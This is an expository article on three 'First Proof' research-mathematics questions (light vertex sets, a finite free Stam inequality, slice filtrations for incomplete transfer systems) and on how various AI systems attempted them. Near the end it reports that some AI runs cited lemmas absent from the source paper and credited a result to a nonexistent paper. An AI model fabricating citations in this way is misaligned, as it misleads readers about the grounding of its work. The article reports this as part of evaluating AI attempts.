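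The original barrier is too large for light sets. Initially, u is ε/2 and all eigenvalues are zero, so the barrier's n terms add up to 2n/ε, but the argument works only if the sum is a small fraction of n. Spielman instead sums over only the σ largest eigenvalues, where σ is εn/42 rounded down. This loses no information about S, because S never has more than σ + 1 vertices, so N has at most σ nonzero eigenvalues. The sum now starts at no more than n/21.

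### Why a suitable next vertex exists

Let t be a vertex outside S, and let B be the rescaled Laplacian of the edges from t to S. Adding t to S changes N to N + B. Write M for (u + δ)I − N, Tr_σ for the sum of the σ largest eigenvalues, and Φ(u) for the barrier of N at level u. The barrier does not rise if

Tr_σ(M⁻²B) / (Φ(u) − Φ(u + δ)) + Tr_σ(M⁻¹B) < 1.

The first term compares the effect of the new edges with the room gained by raising u. The second term accounts for the finite amount by which adding B moves the eigenvalues.

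Spielman sums the left-hand side over every t outside S. Different vertices t bring different edges, so the matrices B sum to at most the identity. In the directions that N already occupies, this bounds the sum of the terms Tr_σ(M⁻¹B) by Tr_σ(M⁻¹). In the remaining directions, M is (u + δ) times the identity, so only the total leverage of the edges leaving S matters. If that leverage is at most 4|S|, where |S| is the number of vertices in S, these directions add at most 4Tr_σ(M⁻¹). The same reasoning applies to M⁻², which gives a factor of 5 in both terms.

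With δ = 21/n, the first term sums to at most 5/δ = 5n/21 over all t. The second sums to at most five times the barrier, which is also 5n/21. There are at least 41n/42 candidates for t, so the average value is at most 20/41. At least half of the candidates therefore have a value of at most 40/41, which is below 1.

The new vertex must also add little to the leverage leaving S. The edges among the vertices outside S have a total leverage smaller than the number of those vertices. Each edge has two ends, so a vertex outside S has on average less than 2 in leverage on its edges to other vertices outside S, and more than half of these vertices have at most 4. Adding one of them to S raises the leverage leaving S by at most 4. More than half of the candidates meet this condition and at least half meet the barrier condition, so some vertex meets both.

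After σ steps, u has risen from ε/2 to ε/2 + 21σ/n, which is at most ε. Every eigenvalue of N is still below u, so S is ε-light.

The number 42 is 2 × 21. The two terms, each with a factor of 5, give 10, and requiring half of the candidates rather than one doubles this to 20. The parameter has to be slightly more than 20 because the vertices already in S are no longer candidates, and Spielman takes 21. The other factor, 2, comes from splitting ε equally between the starting level and the later steps.

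The printed proof has a small error at the start, where it allows any first vertex. In a star, a graph whose only edges join one central vertex to all the others, every edge has leverage 1. If S starts with the centre, adding any other vertex puts an edge of leverage 1 inside S, and the construction cannot continue. Starting with a vertex whose edges have a total leverage of at most 4 fixes the error. Such a vertex always exists because the average total per vertex is below 2.

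### Gemini, ChatGPT and OpenAI's colouring proof

In the organisers' test, Gemini's claimed proof began with some correct statements but was very vague about how to finish, and Spielman doubted that the approach could be made to work. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro said it could not answer the question and instead gave the correct upper bound of 1/2.

An internal OpenAI model, still in training, found a proof some days later. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says in the company's account that the model solved Question 6 two days before Question 4. The proof gives c = 1/256 and also uses the barrier method, but it handles the factor of 1/ε differently: it keeps the ordinary barrier with all its terms and builds many light sets at once, where Spielman builds one.

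The argument colours a quarter of the vertices, one at a time, with about 16/ε colours. It applies the barrier to the rescaled Laplacian of all edges whose ends have the same colour. Each step allows a choice of both the next vertex and its colour. At least 3n/4 vertices are still uncoloured, so there are at least 12n/ε choices. The barrier starts at no more than 2n/ε, and with δ = ε/n the other term contributes at most n/ε. The average over all choices is therefore at most 3/12 = 1/4, below the permitted 1, so a suitable choice exists. At the end, the edges inside all the colour classes together are at most 3ε/4 times the whole graph. Each class is therefore ε-light, and the largest contains at least the average number of vertices.

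This proof is simpler than Spielman's because it needs neither the truncated barrier nor the bound on leverage. Dividing a quarter of the vertices among 16/ε colours would give a set of εn/64 vertices. The final constant is four times smaller because of generous rounding to cover small graphs and values of ε near 1.

### Better constants and computer-checked versions

Neither proof tries to find the best c, and both constants can be improved. Two retirees, Althofer and Wolz, record in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* (2026) how they used ChatGPT 5.2 to look for better constants by changing the proofs' parameters and keeping the arguments. *Light Sets of Vertices with an Improved Universal Constant* (2026), which names ChatGPT as its author, raises Spielman's constant only from 1/42 to 5/206, or about 1/41.2. Spielman's argument can't give a constant above about 1/41 without a new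 idea, because the condition on half of the candidates then fails.

*Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6* (2026) raises the constant in OpenAI's proof from 1/256 to 1/20, and two further notes reach 3/40 and 151/2000. The last, *Milking the pp. 31–34 proof for Question 6*, colours 46 percent of the vertices and starts the barrier at 0.585ε. Its result covers graphs with at least six vertices.

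| Value of c | Decimal | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.0039 | OpenAI's colouring proof |
| 1/42 | 0.0238 | Spielman's proof |
| 5/206 | 0.0243 | Spielman's proof with new parameters |
| 1/20 | 0.0500 | Colouring proof with new parameters |
| 3/40 | 0.0750 | Colouring proof with new parameters |
| 151/2000 | 0.0755 | Colouring proof with new parameters, at least six vertices |
| (2 − √2)/4 | 0.1464 | Cursor |
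| (18 − 12√2)/7 | 0.1471 | Cursor's result, improved by Althofer and Wolz |

With equal steps, the colouring argument gives a constant of at most about 0.09, even when ε is so small that rounding the number of colours no longer matters. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, obtained a constant well above this and about six times Spielman's. According to gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?* (2026), the company's founder Michael Truell said that its agents worked on the problem for four days without hints. They used the same software that had built a web browser a few weeks earlier.

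The group frenzymath used its AI system Archon to translate OpenAI's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This confirmed that the proof is correct. frenzymath's *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation* adds the variants with constants 1/20 and 3/40, at a total cost of about $50. Google DeepMind's *First Proof, Theorem 6* defines an ε-light set in Lean and states the question, but doesn't include a proof.

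Althofer and Wolz conjectured on 7 February, before any of these proofs were public, that c = 1/2 works for every graph. This would match the upper bound from disjoint edges. ChatGPT checked all graphs with three to five vertices for them and found that 1/2 works for each. They also tested many graphs with 16 vertices without finding a counterexample, but their AI systems never came close to a proof.

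## Question 4, Nikhil Srivastava: an information inequality for polynomials with real roots

Stam's inequality is a theorem of information theory about sums of independent random variables. Question 4 asks whether it also holds for polynomials with real roots when a certain way of combining two polynomials replaces addition. Dimitri Shlyakhtenko conjectured in 2015 that it does, and Srivastava proved it with Jorge Garza-Vargas and Zachary Stier. Their proof follows a 1965 proof of Stam's inequality, except at a step that has no direct counterpart for polynomials.

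### Stam's inequality for random variables

If a random variable X has a smooth probability density ρ, its score at a point x is ρ′(x)/ρ(x), the relative rate at which the density changes. The Fisher information I(X) is the average of the squared score. A narrow distribution has a steep density and therefore a large Fisher information. A normal distribution with variance σ² has Fisher information 1/σ².

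Stam's inequality states that, for independent X and Y,

1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y).

For two normal distributions the reciprocals are the variances, which add up, so the two sides are equal.

Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier (2026), in *Finite Free Information Inequalities*, begin from the proof that Nelson Blachman published in 1965. Let Z = X + Y. Blachman showed that the score of Z at z is the average score of X over all the cases in which X + Y = z, and also the average score of Y over the same cases. For any numbers a and b, the score of Z times a + b is therefore an average of a times the score of X plus b times the score of Y. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives

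(a + b)² I(Z) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y).

The right-hand side has no cross term because X and Y are independent and their scores have mean zero. Setting a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) makes the right-hand side equal to a + b. Dividing both sides by (a + b)I(Z) then gives Stam's inequality.

### Adding polynomials

Dan Voiculescu introduced free probability, the theory of noncommuting random quantities, in the 1980s. It applies in particular to large random matrices. Suppose we take two large symmetric matrices A and B and rotate B at random before adding it to A. The distribution of the sum's eigenvalues depends almost entirely on the eigenvalues of A and B, and an operation called free convolution computes it. Voiculescu also defined free versions of entropy and Fisher information. He used them to solve problems about operator algebras that had seemed out of reach, and in 1998 he proved a free Stam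 inequality.

Adam Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava developed a version of this theory for matrices of a fixed size n. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. If we average the characteristic polynomial of A plus the rotated B over all rotations, the result depends only on p and q, the characteristic polynomials of A and B. This average is the finite free convolution p ⊞ q.

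Question 4 defines the convolution by its coefficients. If p has coefficients aₖ and q has coefficients bₖ, where k counts down from the highest power of x, the coefficients of p ⊞ q are

cₖ = sum over i + j = k of [(n − i)! (n − j)! / (n! (n − k)!)] aᵢbⱼ.

An equivalent description uses the roots. Pair each root of p with a root of q, add the two roots in each pair, and form the polynomial whose roots are these n sums. The average of these polynomials over all n! pairings is p ⊞ q. (The released solution leaves out the division by n!, which does not affect the roots.)

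For example, x² − 9 has roots ±3 and x² − 16 has roots ±4. One pairing gives the sums ±7 and the polynomial x² − 49, and the other gives ±1 and x² − 1. The average is x² − 25, with roots ±5.

Joseph Walsh proved in 1922 that if all the roots of p and q are real, so are all the roots of their convolution p ⊞ q. An ordinary average can have complex roots even when p and q have only real ones. For example, the average of (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² is x² + 1.

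### Fisher information for roots

For a monic polynomial p (leading coefficient 1) with distinct roots λ₁, …, λₙ, the score of the root λᵢ is the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all the other roots λⱼ. If the roots were charges on a line, repelling one another with a force inversely proportional to distance, the score would be the total force on λᵢ. The finite free Fisher information Φ(p) is the sum of the squared scores, and it is infinite if p has a repeated root. When we expand the squares, the cross terms cancel, so Φ(p) is also twice the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ)² over all pairs of roots. Φ(p) is therefore large when some roots are close together.

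Question 4 asks whether

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

whenever p and q are monic polynomials of the same degree with only real roots.

In degree 2, the two sides are always equal. The roots ±3 have scores 1/6 and −1/6, so Φ = 2/36 and its reciprocal is 18. For ±4 the reciprocal is 32. The convolution of these two polynomials has roots ±5, and its reciprocal is 50, the sum of the other two. For any two roots, the reciprocal is half the squared gap between them, which is twice their variance. The two sides are therefore equal because the convolution adds variances, as it does in every degree.

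Degree 3 also has a short proof. Shifting all the roots by the same amount does not change Φ, so we can assume that the roots sum to zero and write p = x³ + ax + b. A calculation then gives

1/Φ(p) = −2a/9 − 3b²/(2a²).

The convolution of x³ + ax + b with x³ + a′x + b′ is x³ + (a + a′)x + (b + b′). The inequality therefore reduces to ((b + b′)/(a + a′))² ≤ (b/a)² + (b′/a′)². When the roots are real and distinct, a and a′ are both negative, so (b + b′)/(a + a′) is a weighted average of b/a and b′/a′. Its square is at most the larger of their squares, which is at most the sum of the two.

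The reciprocal can be much larger than the inequality requires. The polynomials with roots −4, 1, 3 and −3, −1, 4 each have a reciprocal of about 1.61, so the sum is about 3.22. They combine to x³ − 26x, whose reciprocal is about 5.78.

From degree 4 on, the coefficients no longer simply add. Even when both sets of roots sum to zero, the last coefficient in degree 4 is a₄ + b₄ + a₂b₂/6, so the argument for cubics fails.

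### Shlyakhtenko's conjecture and its uses

Shlyakhtenko proposed the inequality at a 2015 workshop on operator algebras in Berkeley, as part of a suggestion that all of Voiculescu's information theory should have a finite version. The closest earlier result appears to be Aurelien Gribinski's 2019 theorem that convolving p with another polynomial never lowers the discriminant, the product of the squared differences between the roots. Gribinski also conjectured a stronger inequality, the finite free entropy power inequality.

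This inequality is about the geometric mean of the distances between pairs of roots. The square of that mean for p ⊞ q is at least the sum of the squares of the means for p and q. In the degree 2 example, the distances are 6, 8 and 10, and the two sides are equal because 36 + 64 = 100.

Garza-Vargas and his co-authors derive Gribinski's conjecture from Stam's inequality using Hermite polynomials, which correspond to the normal distribution in this theory. They convolve p and q with Hermite polynomials of growing variance t. The finite free entropy, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, then grows at a rate proportional to Φ. Stam's inequality implies that the combined polynomial's excess in entropy never increases with t. As t grows, all the polynomials increasingly resemble Hermite polynomials and this excess tends to zero, so it cannot be negative at t = 0.

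The results also bear on the older question of how differential operators change the spacing of roots. Marcel Riesz showed that taking the derivative of a polynomial with real roots never reduces the smallest gap between roots. A differential operator with constant coefficients that preserves the degree and keeps all roots real is, up to a constant factor, convolution with a fixed polynomial with real roots. Riesz's theorem extends to these operators but describes only the smallest gap, while Stam's inequality and the entropy power inequality bound averages over all the gaps.

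Differentiation has a counterpart in free probability, the rescaled free convolution power. Shlyakhtenko and Tao showed in *Fractional Free Convolution Powers* that free entropy rises and free Fisher information falls along the continuous family of these powers. In the finite theory, Garza-Vargas and colleagues prove that Φ, suitably normalised, does not increase when one differentiates p and rescales the derivative's roots to restore the variance.

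As the degree grows, the finite inequalities converge to the known free ones, which gives new proofs of them. Entropy converges to its free counterpart as long as the roots do not bunch too closely. Fisher information is less stable, because tiny movements of many roots can change it substantially while hardly changing the entropy. The paper therefore derives Voiculescu's Stam inequality from the entropies rather than directly from its finite version.

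### Scores as velocities

Blachman's proof averages over the cases in which X + Y = z, so it needs X and Y to have a joint distribution, which the roots of p and q do not have. The released solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues print in full, replaces this average with a statement about moving roots.

Let pₜ be the result of running the heat equation backwards from p for time t, which means applying the operator exp(−(t/2) d²/dx²) to p. This flow pushes the roots apart, and each root's initial velocity equals its score. For p = x² − 9, for example, pₜ is x² − 9 − t, with roots ±√(9 + t). The upper root's initial velocity is 1/6, which is its score.

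The convolution commutes with this flow. Let r = p ⊞ q. If we run p for a time at and q for a time bt and then combine them, we get r after a time (a + b)t. The velocities must match too. Write α, β and γ for the lists of roots of p, q and r, and s(α), s(β) and s(γ) for the lists of their scores. Let J be the Jacobian of the map from (α, β) to γ, the matrix that converts small movements of the roots of p and q into movements of the roots of r. Then

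J(a s(α), b s(β)) = (a + b) s(γ).

This equation takes the place of Blachman's identity for conditional averages. Each half of J also takes averages, because it is a matrix with no negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1. But treating the halves separately shows only that Φ(r) is no larger than Φ(p) or Φ(q). Proving Stam's inequality requires controlling both halves together, as Blachman did when he used independence to remove the cross term.

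### Why the Jacobian does not lengthen vectors

The required bound is

‖J(u, v)‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

for all vectors u and v whose entries each sum to zero. The condition on the sums is necessary. If every root of p and q moves by 1, every root of r moves by 2, so the squared length rises from 2n to 4n. Scores satisfy the condition because 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) and 1/(λⱼ − λᵢ) cancel.

To prove the bound, move the roots of p in a straight line with velocity u and those of q with velocity v. The means stay fixed, and the variance of γ remains the sum of the variances of α and β. Differentiating this relation twice with respect to time gives

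‖J(u, v)‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − (γ₁γ₁″ + … + γₙγₙ″),

where γᵢ″ is the acceleration of the i-th root of r. It remains to show that the sum in brackets is not negative, and this step uses hyperbolic polynomials.

A hyperbolic polynomial is a polynomial in several variables, with all terms of the same total degree, that is positive at some fixed vector and has only real roots along every line in that vector's direction. The standard example is the determinant of a symmetric matrix. Along the direction of the identity matrix, its roots are the eigenvalues up to sign, which are always real. The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two matrices is at most the average of its values at the two. Lars Gårding's work in the 1950s extended this to the largest root of any hyperbolic polynomial. In 2001, Heinz Bauschke, Osman Güler, Adrian Lewis and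 Hristo Sendov proved that the sum of the k largest roots is convex for every k.

The average over pairings defines such a polynomial if we treat x, the roots of p and the roots of q as variables. It is hyperbolic in the direction of x because the convolution keeps roots real. With the roots of r in descending order, γ₁ + … + γₖ is therefore a convex function of (α, β). A convex function has a nonnegative second derivative along any straight line, so γ₁″ + … + γₖ″ is at least zero for every k. For k = n it is zero, because the sum of the roots of r is the sum of the roots of p and q.

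The sum in brackets can now be rearranged as

(γ₁ − γ₂)γ₁″ + (γ₂ − γ₃)(γ₁″ + γ₂″) + … + (γₙ₋₁ − γₙ)(γ₁″ + … + γₙ₋₁″).

Every term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, which proves the bound. (The released solution skips the remark about k = n, which matters when γₙ is negative. The full paper includes it.)

The rest is Blachman's argument again. Applying the bound to the equation for the scores gives

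(a + b)² Φ(r) ≤ a² Φ(p) + b² Φ(q),

and the choice a = 1/Φ(p), b = 1/Φ(q) gives the theorem. For the roots ±3 and ±4 these weights are 18 and 32. They turn the scores into (3, −3) and (4, −4), which J sends to (5, −5), and the squared lengths are 18, 32 and 50. The proof assumes distinct roots, but a small perturbation separates any repeated roots, and a limit then covers the general case.

### Why the roots must be real

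The inequality can fail if the roots are not all real. The polynomial x³ + 6x + 1 has only one real root, while x³ − 9x has the roots −3, 0 and 3. Their convolution is x³ − 3x + 1, which has three real roots. Φ is still defined for the first polynomial, but it can be negative because it is a sum of squares of complex numbers. The values of 1/Φ for the two polynomials are −1.375 and 2, which add up to 0.625, but the value for the convolution is only 0.5. The earlier proof for cubics doesn't apply here because a and a′ have opposite signs, so (b + b′)/(a + a′) is no longer a weighted average.

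This gives a quick check on any proposed proof, since one that never uses real roots must contain an error. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt in the organisers' test fails this check. It was the only attempt there at degree 4 and above, and it came from the prompt that discouraged web search. The attempt starts with three pages of standard facts and then turns to Blachman's plan, using the random matrices that define the convolution. It includes the claims that Φ(r) can be read off from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r, and that residue calculus would complete the proof. But the residues of a derivative are always zero, so they can't determine Φ(r).

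Srivastava's main objection was the more basic one that the attempt deals only with the score of r and leaves out the scores of p and q, so it has nothing to compare Φ(r) with.

An internal OpenAI model proved the inequality during the week before the answers came out. Garza-Vargas and his co-authors say its argument differs significantly from their own. They read the proof and believed it was correct, but did not check every line. The group frenzymath has since confirmed the proof by using Archon to translate it into Lean.

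### Equality and later work

Garza-Vargas and his co-authors submitted their paper in February 2026 and revised it that summer after two referees' reports. The revision determines when equality holds. If p and q have distinct roots, equality requires both to be Hermite polynomials, up to shifting and rescaling. If roots can repeat, there are other cases. For example, equality holds for every p when q = xⁿ, because convolving p with xⁿ leaves p unchanged and 1/Φ(xⁿ) is zero.

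Hashemi and Hyun (2026) independently proved the same result for Stam's inequality in *When Finite Free Curves Split*. Both proofs first shift the roots of p and of q to have mean zero, and show that, among vectors whose two halves each sum to zero, J preserves the length only of multiples of (α, β). Equality in Stam's inequality therefore makes the scores of p proportional to its roots. Since the score of a root λ is p″(λ)/(2p′(λ)), there is a constant c for which the polynomial cp″ − xp′ + np vanishes at all n roots of p. Its degree is below n, so it is zero everywhere, which gives a differential equation whose only solutions of degree n are Hermite polynomials.

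The hard part is to show that J shortens every other vector of this kind. Both papers start from William Helton and Victor Vinnikov's theorem that any hyperbolic polynomial in three variables can be written as a determinant. Hashemi and Hyun then use real algebraic geometry. Garza-Vargas and his co-authors study the cone of all (α, β) for which every root of the convolution is positive, and show that its boundary has no flat pieces at sufficiently regular points. They used OpenAI's Codex to draw these cones for n = 3, and report no other use of AI.

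*Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) replaces the squares of the scores in Φ with other powers. It conjectures that the corresponding inequality holds for exponents above 1 and up to 2, and gives counterexamples for every larger exponent it tests. If the conjecture is true and the inequality fails for all larger exponents, 2 is the largest exponent for which it holds.

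*Inequalities for rank-two permanents and finite free convolutions* (2026) studies the convolution using permanents, which are determinants without the minus signs. The sum over pairings is the permanent of the matrix with entries x − αᵢ − βⱼ, which has rank at most two. The paper uses an inequality for such permanents to derive a monotonicity result for the finite free convolution and for a related operation that corresponds to multiplying matrices.

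## Question 5, Andrew Blumberg: sorting spaces with symmetry by their connectivity

Topologists use the slice filtration to sort objects on which a finite group acts. The filtration belongs to a theory with maps called transfers between all pairs of nested subgroups. Question 5 asks for a version for a theory with only some transfers, and for a way to find an object's place in that filtration from its geometric fixed points. Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson answered it with a proof that closely follows Hill and Carolyn Yarnall's proof for the case with all transfers.

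### Spectra and connectivity

Homotopy theory studies the properties of spaces that do not change under continuous deformation. The n-th homotopy group of a space is defined like the fundamental group in Question 7, but with maps from the n-dimensional sphere Sⁿ instead of loops.

These groups are hard to compute, but they become more regular under suspension, an operation that turns Sⁿ into Sⁿ⁺¹. For example, the group of maps from S³ to S² is the integers, while the group of maps from Sⁿ⁺¹ to Sⁿ has order two for every n from 3 on. A spectrum is, roughly, a space of which we keep only this stable information. Suspension of spectra has an inverse, so a spectrum can also have homotopy groups in negative dimensions. A spectrum is connective if all its homotopy groups in negative dimensions are zero.

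A spectrum is n-connective if its homotopy groups vanish below dimension n, and its connectivity is the largest such n. The sphere Sᵏ therefore has connectivity k, though many texts define connectivity to be one lower. Equivalently, a spectrum is n-connective if it can be built by gluing together spheres of dimension n or more.

The Postnikov filtration sorts spectra by connectivity and splits each spectrum into layers, one for each dimension. Wilson (2017) notes in *On categories of slices* that knowing the n-th layer is equivalent to knowing the n-th homotopy group. For example, the lowest layers of the sphere spectrum S⁰ are the integers in dimension 0 and groups of order 2, 2 and 24 in dimensions 1, 2 and 3.

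### Fixed points

When a finite group G acts on a space, each subgroup H has its own set of fixed points, and all these sets matter. For example, C₂, the group of order two, acts on the plane by swapping the coordinates x and y. Adding a point at infinity turns the plane into the sphere S², on which C₂ acts by reflection. The trivial subgroup fixes the whole sphere, while C₂ fixes only the diagonal and the point at infinity, which together form a circle.

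The same construction works for any finite set T on which G acts. The space has one coordinate for each element of T, and G permutes the coordinates. Adding a point at infinity gives a sphere of dimension |T|, the number of elements of T. A point is fixed if its coordinates are equal along each orbit (a set of elements that G moves into one another), so the fixed points form a sphere whose dimension is the number of orbits. If T is G itself, the sphere is called the regular representation sphere. It has dimension |G|, and its fixed points form a circle because there is one orbit. The reflected sphere is the case G = C₂.

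Geometric fixed points extend this idea to G-spectra, which are spectra with an action of G. For each subgroup H, they turn a G-spectrum E into an ordinary spectrum Φᴴ(E). They send a sphere to its fixed sphere and are compatible with gluing. G-spectra also have ordinary fixed points, which contain extra terms from transfers. For the sphere spectrum with G = C₂, the zeroth homotopy group is two copies of the integers for the ordinary fixed points and one copy for the geometric fixed points.

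### Slices and the Kervaire invariant

Hill (2011), in *The Equivariant Slice Filtration*, describes the slice filtration as repeating the Postnikov construction with a different collection of spheres. In the version now common, the regular slice filtration, each building block at level n starts with a sphere of dimension k|H| ≥ n, made from the sum of k copies of the regular representation of a subgroup H. The block has one copy of this sphere for each coset of H, and all of G acts by permuting the copies. A G-spectrum is slice n-connective if one can build it from these blocks. The original version also used spheres of one dimension less.

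Dan Dugger had introduced such a filtration for C₂ to study a form of K-theory due to Michael Atiyah. The name comes from a similar filtration by Vladimir Voevodsky in algebraic geometry. Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel extended Dugger's construction to all finite groups to solve the Kervaire invariant problem. The Kervaire invariant is an obstruction to turning certain manifolds into spheres by cutting and regluing, and the problem is to find the dimensions in which it can be nonzero. They ruled out every dimension above 126. One step was to show that a certain spectrum has no homotopy in dimension −2. They did this using the spectrum's slices, which were simple enough to compute. Hill writes that they were "very lucky", because the filtration is mysterious for many other spectra.

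Yarnall (2015) points out in *The slices of Sⁿ ∧ Hℤ for cyclic p-groups* that a slice, the layer at one level, can have homotopy in several dimensions, unlike a Postnikov layer. For example, let Hℤ be the C₂-spectrum that represents ordinary homology with integer coefficients. Smashing it with the reflected sphere (the smash product is the multiplication of spectra) gives a slice at level 2. Without the group action, the slice's only homotopy is a copy of the integers in dimension 2, but its ordinary fixed points have a homotopy group of order two in dimension 1.

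### Hill and Yarnall's criterion

It is easier to show that a spectrum lies below a given slice level than that it lies at or above it. The first is a calculation of homotopy groups. For the second, one had to build the spectrum from the permitted spheres or show that every map from it to a lower object is trivial. Hill and Yarnall (2017), in *A new formulation of the equivariant slice filtration with applications to Cₚ-slices*, replaced this with a condition on connectivity: E is slice n-connective exactly when

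|H| · conn Φᴴ(E) ≥ n

for every subgroup H, where conn stands for connectivity. The reflected sphere has fixed spheres of dimensions 2 and 1 for subgroups of orders 1 and 2. Both products are 2, so it is slice 2-connective, although its fixed circle has connectivity only 1.

The criterion soon became a standard tool. Hill and Yarnall used it to show that for a cyclic group of odd prime order, three functors determine all the slices of every spectrum. Wilson used it in his algebraic description of slices for general finite groups, and *Characterizing 2-slices over finite groups* (2026) still relies on it.

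Hill and Yarnall also mention filtrations that lie between the Postnikov and slice filtrations and use only some of the regular representations. They say these are useful for studying topological André–Quillen homology, an invariant of ring spectra modelled on the differentials of a commutative ring, but their own paper covers only the regular slice filtration. Question 5 is about the intermediate filtrations.

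### Which transfers a theory allows

The group C₂ acts on the complex numbers by conjugation. The fixed points of the trivial subgroup are all the complex numbers, and the fixed points of C₂ are the real numbers. Two natural maps go from the complex numbers to the real numbers. The transfer sends z to z + z̄, and the norm sends z to zz̄. In equivariant homotopy theory, maps like these from the fixed points of a subgroup K to those of a larger subgroup H are extra structure, and a theory may have them for only some pairs of subgroups.

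Blumberg and Hill studied this structure in *Operadic multiplications in equivariant spectra, norms, and transfers* (2013). They introduced N∞ operads, each of which describes a multiplication that is commutative up to deformation, together with a choice of norms. Later work by several authors showed that, up to equivalence, an N∞ operad amounts to a transfer system. This is a partial order on the subgroups of G, written K → H, that satisfies three conditions:

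- If K → H, then K is contained in H.
- If K → H, then the same holds after conjugating both by any element of G.
- If K → H and J is a subgroup of H, then K ∩ J → J.

Blumberg, Hill and colleagues (2023) recount in *Homotopical Combinatorics* that the number of transfer systems for a cyclic group of order pⁿ, with p prime, is a Catalan number. The group has two transfer systems for n = 1 and five for n = 2.

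### The definition and the theorem

Let O be a transfer system and H a subgroup of G. A finite set T with an action of H is admissible if K → H whenever K is the subgroup that fixes some element of T. In the released solution, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, a G-spectrum is O-slice n-connective if one can build it from the spheres of admissible sets with at least n elements, for all subgroups H, and the copies of these spheres over cosets.

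The theorem needs one more definition. For each subgroup H, let χ(H) be the smallest subgroup K with K → H. It exists because if K → H and L → H, the third condition gives K ∩ L → L, and therefore K ∩ L → H. The index [H : χ(H)], which is |H| divided by |χ(H)|, is the size of the largest admissible orbit. A connective G-spectrum E is O-slice n-connective exactly when

[H : χ(H)] · conn Φᴴ(E) ≥ n

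for every subgroup H. The smallest of these products is therefore the O-slice connectivity of E.

If G is cyclic of prime order p, its only subgroups are the trivial one and G itself. At the trivial subgroup, the condition is always that the underlying spectrum, with the action forgotten, has connectivity at least n. At G, the condition depends on the transfer system. If O allows the transfer from the trivial subgroup, then χ(G) is trivial and the condition is p · conn Φᴳ(E) ≥ n, as in Hill and Yarnall's criterion. If O allows only the trivial relations H → H, then χ(G) = G and the condition is conn Φᴳ(E) ≥ n, which is the Postnikov condition. The reflected sphere has O-slice connectivity 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

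The cyclic group C₄ has one intermediate subgroup, C₂, and five transfer systems.

| Transfers allowed, besides H → H | Factor at C₂ | Factor at C₄ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → C₂ | 2 | 1 |
| C₂ → C₄ | 1 | 2 |
| 1 → C₂ and 1 → C₄ | 2 | 4 |
| all | 2 | 4 |

The last two systems have the same factors, so by the theorem they give the same filtration. Once the transfer from the trivial subgroup to C₄ is available, adding the transfer from C₂ to C₄ does not change the filtration. In general, the filtration depends only on χ, which can be the same for different transfer systems.

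### The proof

To prove one direction, it is enough to check the building blocks. Geometric fixed points are compatible with gluing, so if the inequality holds for every block, it holds for everything built from them. The conditions on a transfer system ensure that an admissible set remains admissible when we restrict the action to a subgroup, so we only need to check G itself. A block that comes from a proper subgroup has no geometric fixed points at G, because G permutes its copies. The remaining blocks are the spheres of admissible G-sets T. The fixed points of such a sphere form a sphere whose dimension is the number of orbits of T. No orbit has more than [G : χ(G)] elements, so [G : χ(G)] times the number of orbits is at least |T|, which is at least n.

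For the converse, suppose that E satisfies all the inequalities. A standard construction called isotropy separation splits E into two parts. The first is built from pieces that come from E restricted to proper subgroups. The second depends only on Φᴳ(E), and topologists call such a spectrum geometric. If both parts are O-slice n-connective, so is E, because the definition allows gluing.

The first part follows by induction. For the trivial group, the theorem is just the definition of connectivity. If it holds for all proper subgroups of G, then E restricted to any of them is O-slice n-connective, and so is everything built from these restrictions.

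The index [G : χ(G)] enters through the second part of E. Passing to geometric spectra removes every cell that G moves. In the reflected sphere, for example, the reflection swaps two discs whose common rim is the fixed circle. Removing the discs leaves the circle, so the 2-dimensional sphere and the circle have the same geometric part. In general, a fixed sphere of dimension k has the same geometric part as the sphere of any admissible set with k orbits. The largest such sphere comes from k copies of the largest admissible orbit and has dimension k · [G : χ(G)]. If Φᴳ(E) has connectivity k, the second part of E is therefore O-slice connective up to level k · [G : χ(G)], which is at least n by assumption.

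The released solution proves this last step in a lemma about spectra with a single nonzero homotopy group, then applies the lemma to all geometric spectra. The general case needs a short extra argument, which the solution leaves to the reader. The proof by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, printed by Feng and colleagues, includes this argument. It builds Φᴳ(E) from ordinary spheres and treats each sphere separately.

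### The unpublished paper

The released solution is an excerpt from "Generalized equivariant slice categories", which does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026. The theorem in the excerpt gives a practical test for a definition that is hard to check directly. To determine whether a spectrum can be built from certain spheres, one only needs to do one connectivity calculation for each subgroup. The excerpt also shows that the new filtration keeps basic features of the old one. For example, the successive truncations of a connective spectrum determine it, and suspending a spectrum raises its level by at least one.

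### Correct statements with incomplete proofs

Blumberg found that the best answers from Gemini and ChatGPT in the organisers' test had essentially the right definition and theorem. Their proofs followed the same outline as Hill and Yarnall's, as his own does, but sketched or garbled some details. Gemini only outlined why the inequalities are sufficient. ChatGPT used geometric objects without defining them. It also claimed to work in the O-stable category without stating what this requires, so some of its later statements lack hypotheses.

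That category differs from the one in the released solution. Blumberg and Hill constructed it in *Equivariant stable categories for incomplete systems of transfers* (2019), and Smith studied it further in *Structural Properties of Equivariant Spectra with Incomplete Transfers* (2021). Its spectra have only the transfers that O allows. The released solution keeps the usual G-spectra, with all their transfers, and uses O only to select the spheres. The question's wording, "the slice filtration on the G-equivariant stable category adapted to O", fits either reading.

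Other runs were much worse. Some cited lemmas that are not in the paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one credited the result to a paper that does not exist. Some made false claims about which spectra the tom Dieck splitting applies to. The splitting is a formula for the ordinary fixed points of spectra that come from spaces, and it does not hold for G-spectra in general.

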